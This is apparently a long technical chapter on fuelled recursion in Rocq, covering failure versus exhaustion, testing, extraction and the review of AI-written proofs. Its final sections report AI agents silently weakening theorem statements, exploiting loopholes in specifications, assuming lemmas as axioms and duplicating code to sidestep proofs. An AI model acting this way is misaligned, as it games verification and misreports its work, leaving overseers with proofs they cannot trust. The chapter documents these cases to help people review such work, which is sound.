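| Fuel | Rule A | Rule B | Parser's result | Value |
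|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `None` | `None` | `None` | – |
| 1 | `None` | 8−(4−2) | 8−(4−2) | 6 |
| 2 | `None` | 8−(4−2) | 8−(4−2) | 6 |
| 3 | (8−4)−2 | 8−(4−2) | (8−4)−2 | 2 |

A common specification for a parser is that printing the tree gives back the original text. If the printer leaves out parentheses, both trees for `8-4-2` satisfy it. The parser is therefore correct by that specification at fuel 2 and at fuel 3, and it returns a result at any fuel from 1 upwards. Someone could prove both a "returns `Some` implies" theorem and sufficiency for this parser, even though raising the fuel from 2 to 3 changes the value of `8-4-2` from 6 to 2.

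Both rules are monotone on their own, but that isn't enough to prove that `parse`, which combines them, is monotone. If rule A returned the answer, it returns the same answer with more fuel, so that case holds. If rule B returned it, the proof requires rule A to still return `None` with more fuel. This isn't guaranteed, because rule A may have returned `None` only because it ran out of fuel.

The fuelled Imp parser in Software Foundations' *Lexing and Parsing in Coq* has this problem. When it runs out of fuel, it returns an error with the message "Too many recursive calls". But its `TRY ... OR` construct discards the message and tries the alternative after any error, including this one. For a sequence of commands, the parser reads one command, then tries to read a semicolon and the rest. If that attempt fails, it returns the one command and the unread text.

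With two units of fuel, the parser can read the first `skip` in `skip; skip` but not the second. It runs out of fuel on the rest, `TRY` catches the error, and the parser returns a single `skip` with the remaining text unread. With three units it returns both commands. The function that parses whole programs uses 1,000 units and reports an error if any text remains, so it doesn't silently shorten the program. But on a sequence of 1,000 `skip` commands, it would report trailing tokens, starting with a semicolon, even though the program is valid. A January 2026 edition of *Lexing and Parsing in Rocq* has the same code for sequences.

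The book's helper for repetition has the same fault. It collects items until one fails to parse, so an item that runs out of fuel looks like the end of the list.

Boolean functions can have this problem too. Once `pow2_f` returns `true` for a number, it still returns `true` with more fuel, but a program that uses it to remove powers of two from a list would keep 1024 at fuel 10 and remove it at fuel 11.

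### Separating failure from exhaustion

The repair is to use a result type with a separate constructor for each outcome, and never to catch exhaustion:

```coq
Inductive result (A : Type) : Type :=
  | Answer (a : A)
  | Failure
  | Exhausted.
Arguments Answer {A}.
Arguments Failure {A}.
Arguments Exhausted {A}.
```

Definition orelse {A : Type} (r1 r2 : result A) : result A :=
  match r1 with
  | Answer a => Answer a
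  | Failure => r2
  | Exhausted => Exhausted
  end.
```

The parser becomes `orelse (ruleA fuel s) (ruleB fuel s)`. On `8-4-2`, it returns `Exhausted` with zero, one or two units of fuel and (8−4)−2 with three or more. The last line of `orelse` is essential. The textbook parser also labels exhaustion, but `TRY` discards the label.

Monotonicity can now cover failures as well as answers. Once a run has finished in either way, more fuel must not change the result:

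```coq
Definition stable {X A : Type} (f : nat -> X -> result A) : Prop :=
  forall fuel fuel' x,
    fuel <= fuel' -> f fuel x <> Exhausted ->
    f fuel' x = f fuel x.
```

Theorem orelse_stable :
  forall (X A : Type) (a b : nat -> X -> result A),
  stable a -> stable b ->
  stable (fun fuel x => orelse (a fuel x) (b fuel x)).
Proof.
  unfold stable.
  intros X A a b Ha Hb fuel fuel' x Hle H.
  assert (Ea : a fuel x <> Exhausted).
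  { intro E. apply H. rewrite E. reflexivity. }
  rewrite (Ha fuel fuel' x Hle Ea).
  destruct (a fuel x).
  - reflexivity.
  - exact (Hb fuel fuel' x Hle H).
  - reflexivity.
Qed.
```

If the combined parser finished, rule A must have finished, since `orelse` would otherwise have returned `Exhausted`. Rule A therefore gives the same result with more fuel. If that result is an answer, the combined parser returns it both times. If it is `Failure`, which is where the proof for `option` got stuck, the parser uses rule B both times, and rule B is stable by assumption.

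The repair makes sufficiency harder to prove. The old parser needed only one of its rules to find an answer, but the new one needs rule A to finish even on text that only rule B can parse. If rule A recurses forever on such text, the parser never returns an answer. This is reasonable if rule B is only for text that rule A rejects, because rule B can't be applied until rule A has rejected the text.

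Languages with exceptions need the same separation, because programs can catch errors. *A Comparison of Big-step Semantics Definition Styles* (Bereczky, Horpácsi and Thompson, 2020) defines a subset of Core Erlang, an intermediate language of the Erlang compiler, in Coq. Exceptions are ordinary results of evaluation, while running out of fuel gives a separate `Timeout`. If running out of fuel raised an exception instead, a program could catch it with `try` and behave differently depending on how much fuel the interpreter had.

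Type checkers also need to distinguish running out of fuel from a negative answer. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a checker for Lean proofs, written in Lean, that uses fuel to limit nested calls to 1,000. One of its functions decides whether two expressions are equal by definition. When this function runs out of fuel, it throws a `deepRecursion` error instead of returning `false`, so its caller doesn't treat the expressions as different. The limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but no limit is enough for every input, because Lean's type theory contains expressions on which this comparison never ends.

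The separate constructor isn't always necessary. Allen (2026), in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, defines a small language that converts between units such as metres and feet. Its evaluator, written in Lean, returns the same failure whether it runs out of fuel or finds mismatched units. Allen proves that the evaluator is still monotone, which holds because no part of it turns a failure into an answer. Allen also proves that every complete, well-typed program evaluates to a value with some amount of fuel, so if such a program fails, it can only be because it ran out of fuel.

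A separate constructor doesn't prevent a vacuous theorem either, since a function that always returns `Exhausted` is stable. The usual type safety theorem for a fuelled interpreter has the same gap. *Big-Stop Semantics* (2025) describes it as saying that, for any amount of fuel, a well-typed program evaluates either to a value of the right type or to a time-out error. An interpreter that always times out satisfies this. For a working interpreter, though, the theorem is useful even for programs that never finish, because it rules out a type error at every point before the fuel runs out. An interpreter that returns `None` for both type errors and time-outs can't have such a theorem, because its result doesn't show which happened.

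### Stability in an AI-written proof of Gödel's theorem

A function that returns an ordinary value when fuel runs out can't be monotone from the start. For example, `bits_d` on 13 returns 3 with three units of fuel and 4 with four. The result of such a function can only become constant from some amount of fuel onwards, so the proof obligation needs an explicit bound. It must state that the result on input `n` is the same for every amount of fuel above `n`.

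A large AI-written development contains lemmas of this kind. *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) reports a formal proof that a system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The proof is in Agda, a proof assistant based on a type theory similar to Rocq's. Anthropic's model Claude wrote all of the roughly 50,000 lines, though Coquand supplied several of the ideas. Claude also wrote the part of the paper that explains the stability lemmas, and Coquand reviewed that part.

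The proof needs a function, `thmT`, that takes the code number of a derivation and returns the code number of the formula it proves. Its value at y may depend on its values at any smaller numbers, so the function builds a table of them, starting from 0. The system of arithmetic under study only allows recursion that runs for a number of steps fixed in advance. That number is the fuel, and it determines how far the table extends. The limit comes from this system, not from Agda's termination check. Claude had difficulty setting up this recursion, and suggestions from ChatGPT helped.

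The stability lemmas state that once the table has reached entry n, extending it leaves the value at n unchanged:

readOff(state at n′) = readOff(state at n) for all n′ ≥ n

Here `readOff` looks up the value recorded for n. These lemmas let Claude prove each equation about `thmT` for any sufficiently large amount of fuel, without having to specify exactly how far to build the table. They also let Claude combine equations that needed different amounts, much as `bits_f_agree` gives two runs a common amount.

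Proving stability could not have exposed the project's more serious mistakes. Claude first worked alone for several days from a paper that contained a false theorem, then announced another route to Gödel's result. Coquand was impressed until it became clear that what Claude had proved had very little to do with Gödel's statement. Later, working from a different text, Claude accepted a specification that required `thmT` to list every provable formula but allowed it to list unprovable ones too, which made the incompleteness theorem trivial to prove. A function that lists unprovable formulas can still give the same result for every sufficient amount of fuel.

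## Running the function on concrete inputs

Sufficiency and monotonicity take some work to prove. Running the function takes seconds, and it exposes `bits_loop`, the digit counter that never answers, on the first try. An evaluation test is a checked statement that the function returns a given value on a given input:

```coq
Example bits_f_13 : bits_f 5 13 = Some 4.
Proof. reflexivity. Qed.
```

In Rocq, if two propositions reduce to the same normal form, any proof of one is also a proof of the other (Melquiond 2026, *Rocq's Conversion and Reduction Engines*). Running `bits_f 5 13` gives `Some 4`, so the trivial proof of `Some 4 = Some 4` also proves the test, `bits_f 5 13 = Some 4`.

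The kernel checks this again at `Qed`, as it does for any proof. In an example in the Rocq Prover manual, the tactic `change_no_check` replaces the goal `False` with `True` without comparing the two. The proof then looks finished, but the kernel rejects it.

The command `Compute bits_f 5 13` also runs the function, but it only prints the result. If someone later breaks the function, the `Example` will fail, but a file that has only the `Compute` command will still compile and print something else.

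One test that returns `Some` disproves the claim that the function never does, which is the statement to be proved in the vacuity probe. It also proves that the amount of fuel used is sufficient for that input. It doesn't show what happens on other inputs, and the result may not hold with other amounts of fuel. For example, `bits_even` returns `Some 4` on 13 with six units of fuel but `None` with seven. If the function has a monotonicity proof, the same input gives the same result with any larger amount.

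### Choosing the tests

Tests should call the wrapper, so that they run with the same fuel users get. Someone who tests the inner function has to choose the fuel, and will naturally choose enough. For example, `bits_f 20 512` returns `Some 10`, but `bits10`, which always supplies ten units of fuel, returns `None` on 512.

The inputs have to include more than the base case. `bits_same`, the version that omits the halving step, is correct on 0 but returns `None` on every other input, so a test on 0 passes even though a test on 1 would catch the error. A function with several recursive branches needs at least one input for each branch.

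Small inputs are cheap enough to test exhaustively:

```coq
Definition answers (n : nat) : bool :=
  match bits10 n with Some _ => true | None => false end.
Example up_to_100 : forallb answers (seq 0 101) = true.
Proof. reflexivity. Qed.
```

Here `seq 0 101` is the list of numbers from 0 to 100, and `bits10` answers on all of them. *Tests and Proofs for Custom Data Generators*, which adds this kind of testing to QuickChick, calls it bounded exhaustive testing and notes that it is often enough to find many errors. It doesn't find this one, because ten units of fuel are enough up to 511:

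```coq
Example last_answer : bits10 511 = Some 9.
Proof. reflexivity. Qed.
Example first_gap : bits10 512 = None.
Proof. reflexivity. Qed.
```

Both tests compile. The second one records a defect, and anyone who wrote `bits10 512 = Some 10` instead would get an error.

One can find the edge by reading the fuel constant in the wrapper and working out which inputs use it up, or by searching. Doubling the input from 1 gives the first `None` at 512, and eight more runs between 256 and 512 place the edge between 511 and 512. The search assumes that larger inputs need more fuel, which isn't true of every function. With 50 units of fuel, the step-counting function `collatz_f` returns a result for every number from 1 to 26, `None` for 27, and `Some 13` for 28. Fuel can also run out on the smallest inputs. The wrapper that calls `bits_f n n` runs out on 0, 1 and 2, and its default of 0 is the right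 answer only for 0.

The expected values should come from a source other than the code under test. If an agent runs its function and pastes the output into an `Example`, the test will pass whatever the function does. This matters most for functions that return a default when the fuel runs out. With ten units of fuel, `bits_d` returns 10 on 1024, so the test `bits_d 10 1024 = 10` compiles. The right answer is 11, as writing 1024 in binary or calling `bit_length` in Python shows.

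### Counting missing answers on random inputs

Random testing can find gaps that nobody thought to look for. According to QuickChick's *BasicUsage.v*, a test needs a property that Rocq can execute, a generator for the inputs, a printer for counterexamples, and a shrinker that makes them smaller.

The obvious property is an executable version of the correctness theorem: if the function returns `Some y`, check y, and otherwise return `true`. But `bits_loop` passes any number of such tests. The property has to treat `None` as a failure, or at least count it:

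```coq
QuickChick (forAll (choose (0, 2000)) (fun n =>
  collect (answers n) true)).
```

`collect` tallies the values of `answers n`. The `true` after it makes every test pass, so QuickChick doesn't stop at the first `None`. `bits10` should give no answer for about 74% of the inputs, since 1,489 of the 2,001 numbers in the range are above 511. If a function also returns `None` for legitimate failures, such as text that doesn't parse, it needs a separate result for running out of fuel, because otherwise the count combines the two.

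The range from 0 to 2000 includes the edge, but a default generator may never reach it. QuickChick gives each generator a size bound and raises it gradually during a run, as Software Foundations' *Core QuickChick* explains. If the bound stays below 512 and the generator respects it, `bits10` returns an answer in every test.

Ng and colleagues warn about a more extreme case, a generator that starts at 0 and flips a coin at each step to decide whether to stop or add one. It returns 0 half of the time and almost never exceeds 30. Its chance of producing a number of at least 512 is 1 in 2^512, so in practice it will never find the gap in `bits10`.

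Ten thousand random tests without a `None` are good evidence that fewer than about 0.03% of inputs from the same distribution fail, but users may send very different inputs.

### Testing the specification

A correct function can still have a bad specification, and Rocq usually can't run a specification. Yang and colleagues' method, COINS, instead substitutes a concrete input and output into the specification and asks a language model to prove the resulting statement. For `is_bits`, the pair (13, 4) is a positive case, whose statement should be provable, and (13, 5) is a negative case, whose statement shouldn't be. The statement for (0, 7) shouldn't be provable either, but it is, because `is_bits` accepts any answer for 0.

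The positive cases came from HumanEval+, an extended version of the benchmark with an average of 756 cases per problem. To get negative cases, the researchers introduced bugs into the correct Python solutions, for example by swapping plus and minus, and kept inputs on which the output was now wrong. They used ten of these per problem. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best prover of the six models, had up to three attempts to prove each case.

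The table gives the share of the 164 problems for which it proved the first positive case and all positive cases:

| Author of the specifications | First case | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 60.98% | 28.05% |
| GPT-5 | 46.34% | 15.24% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 45.12% | 14.63% |
| Human experts | 75.61% | 30.49% |

These were leading models in late 2025, so the numbers are about a year out of date.

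Much of the drop between the two columns is probably due to the prover, so it doesn't show that more than half of Gemini's specifications that passed the first case were wrong. Yang and colleagues treat a failed proof as inconclusive, because the specification may be correct and the proof too hard for the model. The pass rate for the human-written specifications, which experts had reviewed, fell even more steeply.

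None of the specifications that passed every positive case failed a negative one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model attempted a proof only if it first predicted that the specification accepted the wrong output. A wrong prediction could let a loose specification through.

The method exposed real errors. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a specification for a function that returns the first of the longest strings in a list. The specification compiled, but on a list containing "a" twice it required 1 ≤ 0, so no output could satisfy it.

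Tests that evaluate a function are easier to interpret. If `bits10 512 = Some 10` fails, one can run the function and prove that the result is `None`. A failed test is inconclusive only if the computation doesn't finish, which also happened in the COINS experiments. Some test inputs were much larger than the first, and evaluating them with `simpl` or `compute` caused stack overflows. Even with binary numbers, the models sometimes unfolded computations step by step instead of using a faster method, and the checker crashed or timed out.

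### When Rocq can't finish the computation

When a run fails, the usual cause is `nat`, which stores a number n as a chain of n `S`'s. In the forum thread *Compute 121393+121393 causes stack overflow*, a user computing Fibonacci numbers spent hours before realising that the addition was the problem. Dénès's *Towards primitive data types for COQ* shows an old Coq warning that trouble can start anywhere between 5,000 and 70,000, depending on the system and the command. A computation can also become too slow before it runs out of memory. In an example from the Rocq Prover manual, a check that computes the factorial of 8 in unary takes 0.09 seconds, and the same check for 9 takes 0.7 seconds.

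This can prevent tests from reaching the first input on which a fuelled function runs out of fuel. If an agent sees the test on 512 fail and raises the fuel from 10 to 20, the first input without an answer becomes 524,288, more than twice the sum that overflowed in the forum thread.

The advice in the thread was to use binary numbers, which make 121393 × 121393 easy to compute. For `bits_f`, this means writing a second version that takes a binary number but keeps the unary fuel, since 20 layers of `S` are easy to handle. Test results for the second version apply to the original only once the author has proved, by induction on the fuel, that the two versions agree.

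Rocq also has built-in 63-bit integers, which use machine arithmetic, and proofs about them can depend on axioms. In another example from the Rocq Prover manual, running `Print Assumptions` on a proof that 1 − 1 = 0 lists the integer type, subtraction, and an axiom about the equality test. A reviewer should expect these entries and check that there are no others.

If the numbers are manageable but the computation is slow, `vm_compute` often helps:

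```coq
Example bits10_511 : bits10 511 = Some 9.
Proof. vm_compute. reflexivity. Qed.
```

`vm_compute` compiles the expression to bytecode and runs it on a virtual machine. It also marks the proof term so that the kernel does the same when checking the proof. `native_compute` instead compiles the expression to machine code through OCaml. The manual says it is two to five times as fast as `vm_compute`, but recommends it only for computations that take at least 5 to 10 seconds, because compilation itself takes time. With `native_compute`, the kernel's check also depends on the OCaml compiler.

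`vm_compute` is usually faster than `lazy` but can be a worse choice for fuelled functions. It evaluates arguments before calling a function, so if a wrapper supplies `10 ^ 6` units of unary fuel, it builds all million `S` constructors first. The tactic `lazy` evaluates an argument only as far as necessary, which for a short run means a few constructors.

Opaque proofs cause a different failure, in which evaluation stops partway and leaves an unfinished expression. This affects functions that recurse on an accessibility proof, including those made with `Function`, if that proof ends with `Qed`. `vm_compute` doesn't help, because it ignores the reversible opacity set by the `Opaque` command but not the irreversible opacity set by `Qed`.

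In Leroy's method, the proof that the argument gets smaller can be opaque, as long as the accessibility proof is transparent. Another trick, mentioned in Melquiond's slides, is to put extra accessibility constructors in front of the proof before running the function. Evaluation uses these up first and may finish before it reaches the opaque part. The constructors act much like fuel, except that running out of them leaves the expression not fully evaluated instead of returning `None`.

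Ordinary fuelled functions avoid this problem because they recurse on a number. A wrapper whose fuel is an axiom, as in CompCert-SSA, is the exception. Rocq can't reduce an unspecified number to `O` or `S k`, so evaluation gets stuck at the function's first `match`, and the wrapper can only run outside Rocq.

### Running the extracted code

Extraction turns the function into a program in OCaml, Haskell or Scheme, the languages that *Program extraction* (Filliâtre and Letouzey) lists for the current version. The program can run on much larger inputs, especially if the author replaces unary numbers with machine integers. QuickChick also extracts its tests to OCaml, so it can run thousands of cases quickly.

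When the function is extracted to OCaml and run there, the result is no longer a theorem. Accepting a Rocq proof of `bits10 511 = Some 9` requires trusting the kernel, while accepting a printed `Some 9` requires trusting the extraction mechanism, the OCaml compiler and runtime, and the code that reads the input and prints the output.

Hand-written replacements add to this list. *Extracting OCaml from Rocq*, a textbook chapter, shows how to map `nat` to OCaml's `int` and addition to OCaml's `+`, and warns that the correctness of such translations is "entirely your responsibility". Rocq doesn't check them and just copies the replacement text into the output file, according to an older chapter of the Rocq manual, *Extraction of programs in Objective Caml and Haskell*. Mapping subtraction to OCaml's `-`, for example, would be wrong because 2 − 3 is 0 in `nat` and −1 in OCaml. OCaml's integers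 also wrap around when they get too large, which a `nat` never does.

If users will run the extracted program, it is worth testing too, because Rocq evaluates the original definitions and so tests inside Rocq can't reveal a mistake in code that extraction substitutes for them. If the extracted program returns `None` on a small enough input, the author can copy that input into an `Example` and have the kernel confirm the result.

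## Reviewing an AI-written development

Proofs and tests are useful only if they are about the right statements. An AI agent working in a Rocq file can edit a theorem's statement as easily as its proof, and the kernel will accept a weak theorem as long as its proof is valid.

### A compiler theorem that lost its fuel bound

The closest documented case to a vacuous fuel theorem comes from CertiCoq, a compiler that translates Rocq programs into C and WebAssembly. Much of the compiler was already proved correct in Rocq. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the proof for one more stage using Claude Opus 4.6. This stage puts programs into administrative normal form (ANF), which gives every intermediate result a name. For example, `f (g x)` becomes `let y = g x in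 let r = f y in r`.

The agent wrote about 7,800 lines of Rocq in about 96 hours, using as a template the proof for a similar stage, which had taken human experts several months. Paraskevopoulou sent the agent 114 prompts and wrote almost none of the proof. Paraskevopoulou's abstract for the journal version gives about 6,000 lines of proof and 94.5 hours.

Fuel in this project was part of the semantics, the definition of what programs in the two languages do, and was not added to satisfy the guard checker. CertiCoq defines evaluation as a relation between a program, an amount of fuel and a result, which is either a value or "out of time". A program that never finishes gives "out of time" for every amount of fuel, which lets the proof cover such programs.

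The main theorem, which the agent proved, is that if a source program evaluates to a value, the compiled program evaluates to a corresponding value. This is stronger than a "returns `Some` implies" theorem because it guarantees that the compiled program gives a result. But the theorem doesn't cover source programs that run forever, so a compiler that turned every endless loop into a program that returns 42 would still satisfy it.

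A further theorem was meant to close this gap. Whenever the source program runs out of time with some amount of fuel, the compiled program should also run out of time with at least that much. In simplified notation:

```coq
forall f_src, source_oot f_src ->
  exists f_trg, f_src <= f_trg /\ target_oot f_trg
```

Here `source_oot f` means that the source program runs out of time with `f` units of fuel, and `target_oot f` means the same for the compiled program. If the source program never terminates, it runs out of time with any amount of fuel, so the compiled program must run out of time with some amount at least as large. Suppose the compiled program could finish with 500 units. By monotonicity it would also finish with any larger amount, but it must run out of time with some amount of at least 500. So the compiled program never terminates either.

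The statement is false because the translation can save steps. Not counting the body of the called function, applying one variable to another, `x1 x2`, takes three steps in the source language, one for the application and two for the variable lookups. The translation, `let r = x1 x2 in ret(r)`, takes only two, one for the application and one for a lookup. With two units of fuel, the source program runs out but the compiled program finishes. The compiled program also finishes with any larger amount, so no suitable `f_trg` exists.

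The counterexample shows that the bound is too strict for the way the two languages count steps. It doesn't show that the compiler mistreats programs that run forever, since `x1 x2` finishes in this example. Paraskevopoulou thinks that adjusting the step costs would fix the proof. CakeML, another verified compiler, inserts instructions that only use up fuel. A looser bound would also be enough, as long as it forced the target's fuel to grow without limit as the source's does.

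The agent removed the bound altogether:

```coq
forall f_src, source_oot f_src ->
  exists f_trg, target_oot f_trg
```

It then supplied zero for `f_trg`. With no fuel, every program times out before it starts, including the one that returns 42, so the new statement is true whatever the compiler does. Similarly, anyone can prove `exists fuel, bits_f fuel n = None` by choosing zero, and the same proof works for the broken versions of `bits_f`.

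Paraskevopoulou considers this the most concerning behaviour in the experiment, because the agent made the change without reporting the difficulty. The change came to light during work on the top-level theorem. This is unsurprising because a theorem about endless programs needs ever larger amounts of fuel, and the weakened lemma supplies only zero. If the lemma had been the last result in the file, Rocq would not have reported a problem. The agent was able to diagnose the obstacle, since it gave a correct explanation and counterexample when Paraskevopoulou asked for them.

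The paper's final theorem covers only programs that finish. In a follow-up post, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), Paraskevopoulou reports that language models have since helped extend the proof to programs that run forever and to a richer source language. The work involved some frustration, and GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's Codex was considerably more effective at it. The post doesn't explain how the new proof handles the fuel bound.

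### Altered, faulty and missing specifications

Agents were still changing statements in September 2026. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes building a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Spiwack wrote the specifications in Rocq and left nearly all of the code and proofs to a coding agent. The agent altered specifications and assumed lemmas as axioms instead of proving them. Once it duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a refactored version was correct. After such a duplication, the old theorem can still compile because it is about the old copy, while users run the new copy, which has no theorem.

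A ban on changing specifications would not have worked for this project, because the solver's main invariant was about 50 lines long and Spiwack's own version left parts out. When the agent concluded that a statement was unprovable, it produced counterexamples that Spiwack found useful for seeing what was wrong. Changes are a problem when the author doesn't hear about them. By the end, the proof file had more than 7,000 lines, and Spiwack no longer knew what was in it.

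An agent can also exploit a mistake in the statement without changing it. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent solved 10 of the 12 problems from a university mathematics competition, given Rocq versions of them. Problem A3 describes a game in which two players take turns and a player with no legal move loses. The formal statement represented a strategy as a function that returns an `option`, so a strategy could decline to move. The agent used the strategy "never move", which was compatible with any game, to prove in 67 minutes that the second player wins.

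This is the same trick as `bits_loop`, but with a strategy instead of a program. When asked to close the loophole, the agent worked on a strengthened statement for about nine hours before concluding that the encoding itself was flawed. Baudart and colleagues then pointed it to a formalisation in which the current player must produce a valid move. With that version, it found a genuine proof in about an hour.

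The Lean solution that returned an empty list for "sort and remove duplicates" is a similar case. *A benchmark for vericoding* had safeguards to stop models from editing the specification, but these didn't help because the specification was already wrong. The task file contained a commented-out test that expected a list of six numbers, and running it would have exposed the empty list. In a sample of successful solutions in three languages, the researchers found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

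The risk is greater when the model also writes the specification. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had an agent build an interpreter for 47 RISC-V instructions. The agent wrote the Rocq code, theorems and proofs in under 30 minutes, then extracted the code to C++. Nobody reviewed any of it during the run. They argue that this approach rules out hallucinations because it is "structurally impossible" for an implementation that violates its specification to pass verification.

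That is true of the specification the agent wrote, which may not be the one the user wanted. In this system, an agent that repeatedly fails to prove a theorem reviews the theorem, the code and the types, and rewrites whatever it identifies as departing from the original requirement. The agent can therefore replace a hard theorem with an easier one with no human involved.

The theorems for individual instructions are fairly strong. For example, they determine the address one jump instruction jumps to and the return address it saves. The theorems about `step`, the function that selects and runs an instruction, are much weaker. They include proofs that the register file keeps its 32 entries, that register zero stays zero, and that instructions unrelated to memory don't change it. A `step` that returned the machine's state unchanged would satisfy all of these.

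The evidence that `step` works comes from tests. A language model wrote 265 tests, and the extracted program passed them all. Fang and Xiong also fuzzed the program for 12 hours on 98.2 million automatically varied inputs and found no crashes or hangs. That is useful evidence about the C++ code, but this kind of fuzzing doesn't check whether the answers are right. It would also miss fuel exhaustion, because a function that runs out of fuel and returns `None` neither crashes nor hangs.

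The interpreter may not use fuel. Fang and Xiong don't mention any, and the `step` function they print handles one instruction without recursion. The paper doesn't show the loop around `step` that is needed to run a whole program. If that loop is in the C++ code, Rocq doesn't check it. If it is in Rocq, it needs fuel or a similar limit, because a RISC-V program can run forever.

The extreme case is a program with no specification to satisfy. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing system that writes programs in Dafny and ran it on the HumanEval problems with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. Of those it accepted, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had no general claim about their output to prove, though it still had to prove that they terminate. These programs are therefore certain to return a result, but not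 necessarily a correct one, which is the opposite of the gap in `bits_loop`.

Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a predicate or function defined in the specification. The other 98.1% are not necessarily vacuous. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a postcondition written directly into the program, such as "the result is twice the input", can be meaningful without naming anything in the specification. A postcondition that names a predicate can also be vacuous, if the predicate is always true. The 94.7% figure is more informative, though it is probably due in large part to the system's prompt, whose example program has no postcondition.

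### Fixing the statements before the run

Given these cases, it seems best to settle the top-level statements before the agent starts. For the digit counter, the main statement is `forall n, is_bits n (bits n)`, where `bits` is the wrapper. A human should write it, or at least read it closely, while changing it doesn't yet mean discarding a proof.

Reviewers should test the statement before anyone tries to prove it. They can substitute a function that always returns `None`, as in the earlier test, or one that always returns a constant. Returning `None` would have exposed the strategy that never moves, and returning the empty list would have exposed the sorting specification. Reviewers should also put a few known input–output pairs into the specification, including edge cases such as zero.

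The agent also needs a way to report that it can't prove a statement because the statement is false. In one prompt, Paraskevopoulou asked the agent to check that a lemma was true before proving it, and added, "If you find that it is not true, tell me instantly." An instruction to prove that the fuel is sufficient can likewise let the agent give a counterexample instead, such as a proof that `bits10 512 = None`. Rocq can check the counterexample, so the author doesn't have to rely on the agent's claim.

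The statements should then go into files of their own. Spiwack recommends keeping the important ones visually separate, with at most trivial proofs, because a changed lemma is easy to overlook among thousands of lines of updated proofs. (Spiwack admits to not having done this for the SAT solver.) For the digit counter, `Spec.v` could hold the definition of `is_bits`, improved so that it accepts only 0 as the answer for 0. The agent would write `Bits.v`, and a third file, `Check.v`, would state what the author expects to find there:

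```coq
From Dev Require Spec Bits.
Theorem total : forall n, Spec.is_bits n (Bits.bits n).
Proof. exact Bits.bits_correct. Qed.
Theorem sound : forall fuel n k,
  Bits.bits_f fuel n = Some k -> Spec.is_bits n k.
Proof. exact Bits.bits_f_correct. Qed.
Theorem enough : forall fuel n,
  n < fuel -> exists k, Bits.bits_f fuel n = Some k.
Proof. exact Bits.bits_f_enough. Qed.
Theorem mono : forall f1 f2 n k, f1 <= f2 ->
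  Bits.bits_f f1 n = Some k -> Bits.bits_f f2 n = Some k.
Proof. exact Bits.bits_f_mono. Qed.
Example at_13 : Bits.bits 13 = 4.
Proof. reflexivity. Qed.
Example at_512 : Bits.bits 512 = 10.
Proof. reflexivity. Qed.
```

`Dev` is the project's name. Each theorem in `Check.v` restates what the author wants and uses the agent's theorem as its proof. If the agent has weakened a theorem, added a premise to it or deleted it, `exact` fails and `Check.v` doesn't compile.

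The file uses `Require` rather than `Require Import`, so every name has to include the file it comes from. `Spec.is_bits` therefore always means the author's version, even if an agent defines a weaker `is_bits` in `Bits.v` and proves the theorem about that. If the agent has copied the definition unchanged, `exact` still works, since Rocq can unfold both copies and check that they are the same.

Baudart and colleagues built a tool on the same principle, `rocq_verify`, which seals the agent's work inside a module and tries to derive the original theorem from it. In an earlier experiment, where only the compiler checked the results, their agent failed on 46 of 244 theorems. In 20 of those failures, the file compiled but didn't prove the intended theorem. The agent had used `Admitted`, which accepts a theorem without a proof, in 14 of them, and in the other six it had redefined a type so that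 the theorem meant something else.

The tool wrongly rejected proofs for two of the competition problems. Both used inductive types, and Rocq treats two inductive types as different even if their definitions are identical. Defining such types in `Spec.v` and importing them into the agent's file avoids the problem.

### Comparing the statements and reading the definitions

After each run, the reviewer should compare `Spec.v` and `Check.v` with the originals or, better, compile the agent's work against copies that the agent cannot edit. Nobody can follow everything an agent does during a run. In the CertiCoq project, the agent edited or wrote files 1,209 times in five days, sometimes working unattended for hours. Checking that the files compile isn't enough. At one point, Paraskevopoulou had to tell the agent that a file compiled only because the agent had erased the proof.

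The helper lemmas don't need the same protection. If the agent weakens one too much, it can no longer prove the top-level theorem, as happened with the fuel bound. The agent may waste hours before discovering this, but it can't finish with a false result.

Lee and Kang (2026) worked this way on a much larger project, described in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA*. Their processor can execute instructions in a different order from the program, which makes it faster but harder to get right. The main theorem is that, for any number of cores, the design behaves only in ways that a formal model of RISC-V allows. Claude and Codex agents wrote most of the proofs. They could change invariants and helper lemmas freely, but needed the researchers' approval to change the agreed hardware design or the specifications.

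Even when a theorem's statement is fixed, its meaning can change if the definitions it uses change. When an agent adapted an existing model of RISC-V for the project, Lee and Kang had it record the original source next to each new definition. They then compared about 500 lines of generated definitions with the originals by hand. This is a manageable amount to read, and it covers the part of the development where an error would change what the theorem means.

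The researchers needed to pay close attention to the model. When an agent added atomic instructions, which read and write memory in a single operation, its rule ruled out some orderings that the hardware can produce. The researchers suggested a better rule, based on one the model already had for similar instructions. Proofs usually get stuck when a model is too strict, as this one was, but a model that is too permissive makes the proof easier, so only a reader is likely to notice the mistake.

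Agents can also help with the review. One found that an intermediate specification left out a state that loads pass through, gave examples of forbidden behaviour that the specification allowed, and proposed the right fix.

Like a partial correctness theorem, a theorem of this form does not guarantee progress. If it requires only that the model allow every finite behaviour of the hardware, a processor that never completes an instruction satisfies it. Tests are a good complement, and Lee and Kang ran their core on the official RISC-V tests for the instructions it supports. The expected results in those tests came from outside the project, unlike those in the interpreter's 265 generated tests.

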